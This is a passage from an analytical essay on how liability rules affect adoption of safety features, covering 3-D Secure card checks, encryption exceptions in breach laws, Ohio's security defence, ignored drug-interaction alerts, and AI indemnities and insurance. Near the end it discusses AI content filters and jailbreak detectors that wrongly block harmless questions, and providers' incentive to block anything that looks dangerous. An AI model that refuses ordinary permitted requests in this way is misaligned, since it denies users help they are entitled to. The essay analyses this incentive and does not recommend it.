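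An online shop can't read a card's chip, and it generally pays for fraud itself. It can pass that loss to the bank that issued the card by using 3-D Secure, a system through which the bank checks the buyer's identity. The shop can choose to use it for all, some or none of its orders.

The first version of 3D Secure asked the buyer for a password in a pop-up window. Many buyers had forgotten the password, or thought the window was a scam, and gave up. An article from that period, FF News' *New data shows a fifth of payments going to 3D Secure are lost*, put the share of lost payments at 22%. The second version, released in 2016, sends the bank more information about the order, so the bank can often approve the buyer without asking for anything. The bank takes on the liability either way.

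Most US merchants turned down the offer. *Why 3-Domain Secure should be adopted in the U.S.* (Pandy, 2017) put adoption at about 3% of US merchants in 2013 and around 10% by early 2017. Use was lower still when measured by payments. *CNP Fraud and the Role of 3-D Secure* (Mattei and Conroy, 2023) found that the system protected 2.7% of online card payments in unregulated markets such as North America, compared with 25% to 50% in places that require strong identity checks, such as Europe and Australia. The survey covered only 20 bank executives and had a commercial sponsor, but the gap is too large for those limitations to explain.

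Online retailers that didn't use 3-D Secure usually feared losing customers, Digital Commerce 360 reported. A 2024 experiment by the payments company Stripe suggests that this fear had some basis. *The truth about 3DS and conversion* (Batra and Blujdea, 2026) reports that when Stripe requested 3-D Secure on some US orders, the share of attempted purchases that succeeded fell from 87% to 82%. Most of these buyers saw no extra step, but banks were more likely to decline their orders because they took the request itself as a sign that something was wrong.

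(Payments Dive describes the same numbers differently, as approval rates of 87% when the bank challenged the buyer and 82% when it didn't. On that account, the cost of using the system at all is less clear.)

Suppose our retailer had the drop that Batra and Blujdea describe. Of every 1,000 customers who try to place a $100 order, 870 succeed without the check and 820 with it. If the retailer makes $20 on each order, losing those 50 orders costs it $1,000 in profit. In return, it no longer pays for fraud on the orders that go through. Hayashi's figures imply that US merchants lost about $14.50 to fraud per $10,000 of online debit sales on the main networks in 2023. At that rate, fraud on the $87,000 of orders placed without the check would come to about $126, roughly an eighth of the lost profit.

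The check would pay for itself on suspicious orders if more than about 1.15% of the money spent on them was fraudulent, which is about eight times the average. A sensible shop would therefore use it only on its riskiest orders, as most North American merchants do. Mattei and Conroy found that fraud in North America was nearly six times higher on payments protected by 3-D Secure than on online payments overall. Banks then have good reason to distrust those payments and decline more of them, which makes other shops less willing to use the system.

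A legal requirement can break this cycle, because a request stops being suspicious once every shop has to make it. Japan required 3-D Secure checks from April 2025. *The conversion paradox*, by Batra and Blujdea, reports Stripe data showing that the number of payments going through 3-D Secure quadrupled while 93% of purchases still succeeded. Payment disputes fell by more than 30% from a year earlier, and Stripe later put the drop at more than 50%. Stripe sells this service, and Japanese buyers were already used to one-time passwords, so other countries may not do as well.

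US shops may be benefiting more from these checks too. Ravelin, which sells fraud prevention, reports in its *Global Payments Report 2026* that 88% of US checks succeeded between January and July 2025, up from 41% in the same months of 2024. But it also reports that more American buyers faced an extra step.

In 2026 Visa began to offer US merchants a small discount, five cents on a $100 order, if they send the bank extra data about the buyer. The merchant stays liable for fraud, but the bank can't interrupt the purchase to challenge the buyer. Blujdea said Visa added the discount because so few US merchants used 3-D Secure. For two decades, merchants could have used it to shift their fraud losses to someone else, but they mostly didn't.

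### Encryption and lost patient records

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. US state laws generally require companies that lose customers' data to notify those customers, which is expensive and often leads to lawsuits. Most states make an exception if the data were encrypted and the thief didn't get the key. Healthcare IT News' *The ultimate breach insurance policy* counted 47 states with such an exception, and Holland & Hart's *Encrypt your devices or face HIPAA penalties* describes a similar one in federal health law.

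These rules reward one safety feature, but they don't move a loss from one company to another. A hospital can encrypt its laptops without asking permission, though it has to buy the software and manage the keys, and its doctors may have to enter another password.

The exception for encrypted data applies only if the encryption meets the legal standard. Tennessee removed its exception in 2016, then restored it a year later for data encrypted to a named federal standard (Cook, 2024). Encryption doesn't always spare a company from notifying the people affected. After a thief stole an encrypted laptop from an Illinois hospice, the hospice still notified its patients. *Encryption -- Not Always the "Silver Bullet"* (Mintz, 2010) uses the case to stress staff training.

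Comparing data losses at hospitals that encrypt and hospitals that don't could mislead, because a hospital with especially valuable records may be more likely both to buy encryption and to attract thieves. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Tucker and Miller 2013, first released in 2011) uses the state laws to get around this problem. An exception for encrypted data gives a hospital a reason to encrypt but shouldn't otherwise affect how often it loses records. This let Tucker and Miller estimate the effect of encryption from hospitals that adopted it because of their state's law.

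"Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data" found no evidence that encryption reduced publicised data losses. Losses from insider fraud and missing computer equipment rose. Its explanation is that encryption doesn't stop an employee who already has access, and that it needs careful data management to work. A hospital that relies on encryption may also become less careful about who can open the records or take a laptop home.

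The result is stronger than it first appears because the exception frees hospitals from reporting some losses of encrypted data, which should have lowered the number of publicised losses even if encryption prevented none. However, the study counted incidents, not the harm they caused, and a thief who can't read a stolen laptop's files does patients much less damage. The estimate also depends on states with and without the exception being alike in other ways that affect data losses, which is difficult to prove.

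The closest equivalent for an AI deployer is a filter that meets a contract's condition but doesn't address the real problem. For example, a retailer could run a faultless check for copied text and still give every employee access to its chat logs.

### Legal defences for a whole security programme

Some states reward general good practice instead of a single feature. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a business a defence in data-breach lawsuits that allege it failed to take reasonable security measures. To use the defence, the business must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. When the institute revises its framework, the business has a year to update its programme.

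Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut did too, but its law protects a qualifying business only from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

A broad defence avoids the main weakness of the encryption rule, since a business can't qualify by buying one product. But it is much harder for the business to know in advance whether its programme "reasonably conforms". It has to prove in court that it does after a data breach, probably with expert witnesses, and the defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract.

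It is also hard to tell whether these laws have improved security. Businesses in Ohio don't register their programmes with the state, so nobody can easily count how many adopted one because of the law. Large companies often follow a recognised framework already because their customers or insurers ask for it, and small ones may never have heard of the defence.

### Drug warnings that doctors ignore

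Fear of liability seems to have led to too many safety warnings in hospital software. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks for allergies, dangerous combinations and wrong doses, and shows a warning if it finds a problem. The software company and the hospital decide which warnings to run, and the doctor can usually dismiss each one.

No statute requires a hospital to show every drug-interaction warning. But if a hospital switches one off and that combination of drugs then harms a patient, the patient's lawyer can easily argue that the hospital should have left it on. Nobody is likely to sue because a doctor saw too many warnings. In a 2011 Health Affairs article, Kesselheim, Cresswell and colleagues suggested that software companies and hospitals could cut the number of warnings without greatly increasing their legal risk.

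Drug safety warnings take up doctors' time, and doctors stop paying attention to them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings.

In a 2014 study, *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues looked at about 157,000 warnings in outpatient clinics. Doctors overrode about 53% of them, and when the researchers reviewed a sample of those overrides, they judged about 53% appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors were right to dismiss roughly 44,000 warnings and wrong to dismiss 39,000. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors are careless. They may have clicked past warnings that mattered because they saw too many unnecessary ones.

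Liability is probably not the only reason drug-interaction software gives too many warnings. Software companies often buy their lists of interactions from publishers, who have their own reasons to leave nothing out, and a hospital needs expert staff to decide which warnings to remove. Specialists also disagree about which warnings are useless. The evidence that liability contributes comes mainly from legal arguments and accounts from people in the industry, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

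AI filters can go wrong in a similar way. A provider worried about lawsuits has a reason to block anything that looks dangerous, because it can be sued for a harmful answer but almost never will be for blocking a question about painkillers. A doctor can dismiss a bad warning and carry on, but a shopper can't override a filter and may leave. The retailer then has a reason to switch the whole filter off, including for the questions it was right to block.

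### Comparing the cases

Four things help explain these results: whether anyone can easily tell that the feature was on, how often losses happen, whether the rule enforces itself, and how much the feature bothers its users.

| Rule | Clear test | Frequent losses | Automatic enforcement | Low cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 3-D Secure in the US | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
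| Exceptions for encrypted data | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Ohio's legal defence | No | No | No | Varies |
| Liability for drug warnings | No | No | No | No |
| AI indemnities | Microsoft and GitHub mostly; others less so | No | No | Varies by feature |
| AI insurance | Not yet | No | Only through the premium | Varies by feature |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison. The same card networks ran both rules, enforced them the same way and applied them to losses shops had every week. Chips reached most storefronts within four years, while 3-D Secure handled about 3% of North American online payments two decades after its launch. The biggest difference was the feature's effect on sales. The comparison is imperfect because shops could limit 3-D Secure to suspicious customers but couldn't do the same with chips.

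Card payments offer a clear test because each one leaves a record of whether the terminal read the chip. Microsoft's copyright conditions come fairly close to that clarity because they name particular filters and modes, though a retailer may still be unsure whether its assistant counts as "open text generation". Amazon's wording, "available filters and other tools", is vaguer and closer to Ohio's "reasonably conforms". Most insurers have barely begun to name AI safety features in their policies. Even when insurers ask about a specific feature, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor login, a business can answer yes when it has protected only one system.

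A shop that ignored the chip rule had frequent losses, with chargebacks on its next few statements. The retailer without a filter in the earlier example had a 0.5% chance of a lawsuit each year, or one every 200 years on average, so it will almost certainly never learn from experience that its settings were wrong. An insurer can help by turning that rare loss into a yearly bill. A $5,400 discount for running a filter appears in the retailer's accounts every year, even if nobody ever sues.

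Banks enforce liability for card fraud automatically. When someone makes a fraudulent purchase using a card's magnetic stripe, the bank checks the payment record and takes the money back from the merchant. An AI provider or insurer has to examine the deployer's settings long after the event, and the two sides may argue about what the contract means. A provider could make enforcement more automatic by showing the deployer whether its current settings qualify for cover, using the same records that Trout and colleagues want providers to share with insurers.

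AI safety features vary a lot in how much they inconvenience users. Logging and checks for copied text rarely interrupt anybody, so tying liability to them has a fair chance of working. Content filters and jailbreak detectors, like 3-D Secure, sometimes turn away real customers.

Sales lost to mistaken blocks could outweigh the value of cover. At the 1.83% rate of mistaken blocks in the test of Llama Guard, a shop that handled 1,000 harmless questions an hour, around the clock, would block about 160,000 a year. Ordinary shoppers would probably be blocked less often than that. But if just one in 300 of those blocks lost the shop a sale worth $20 in profit, it would lose about $10,700 a year. The $8,000 filter in the earlier example was worth $9,600 a year to a retailer whose cover depended on it, so lost sales alone could be enough to make the retailer switch it off.
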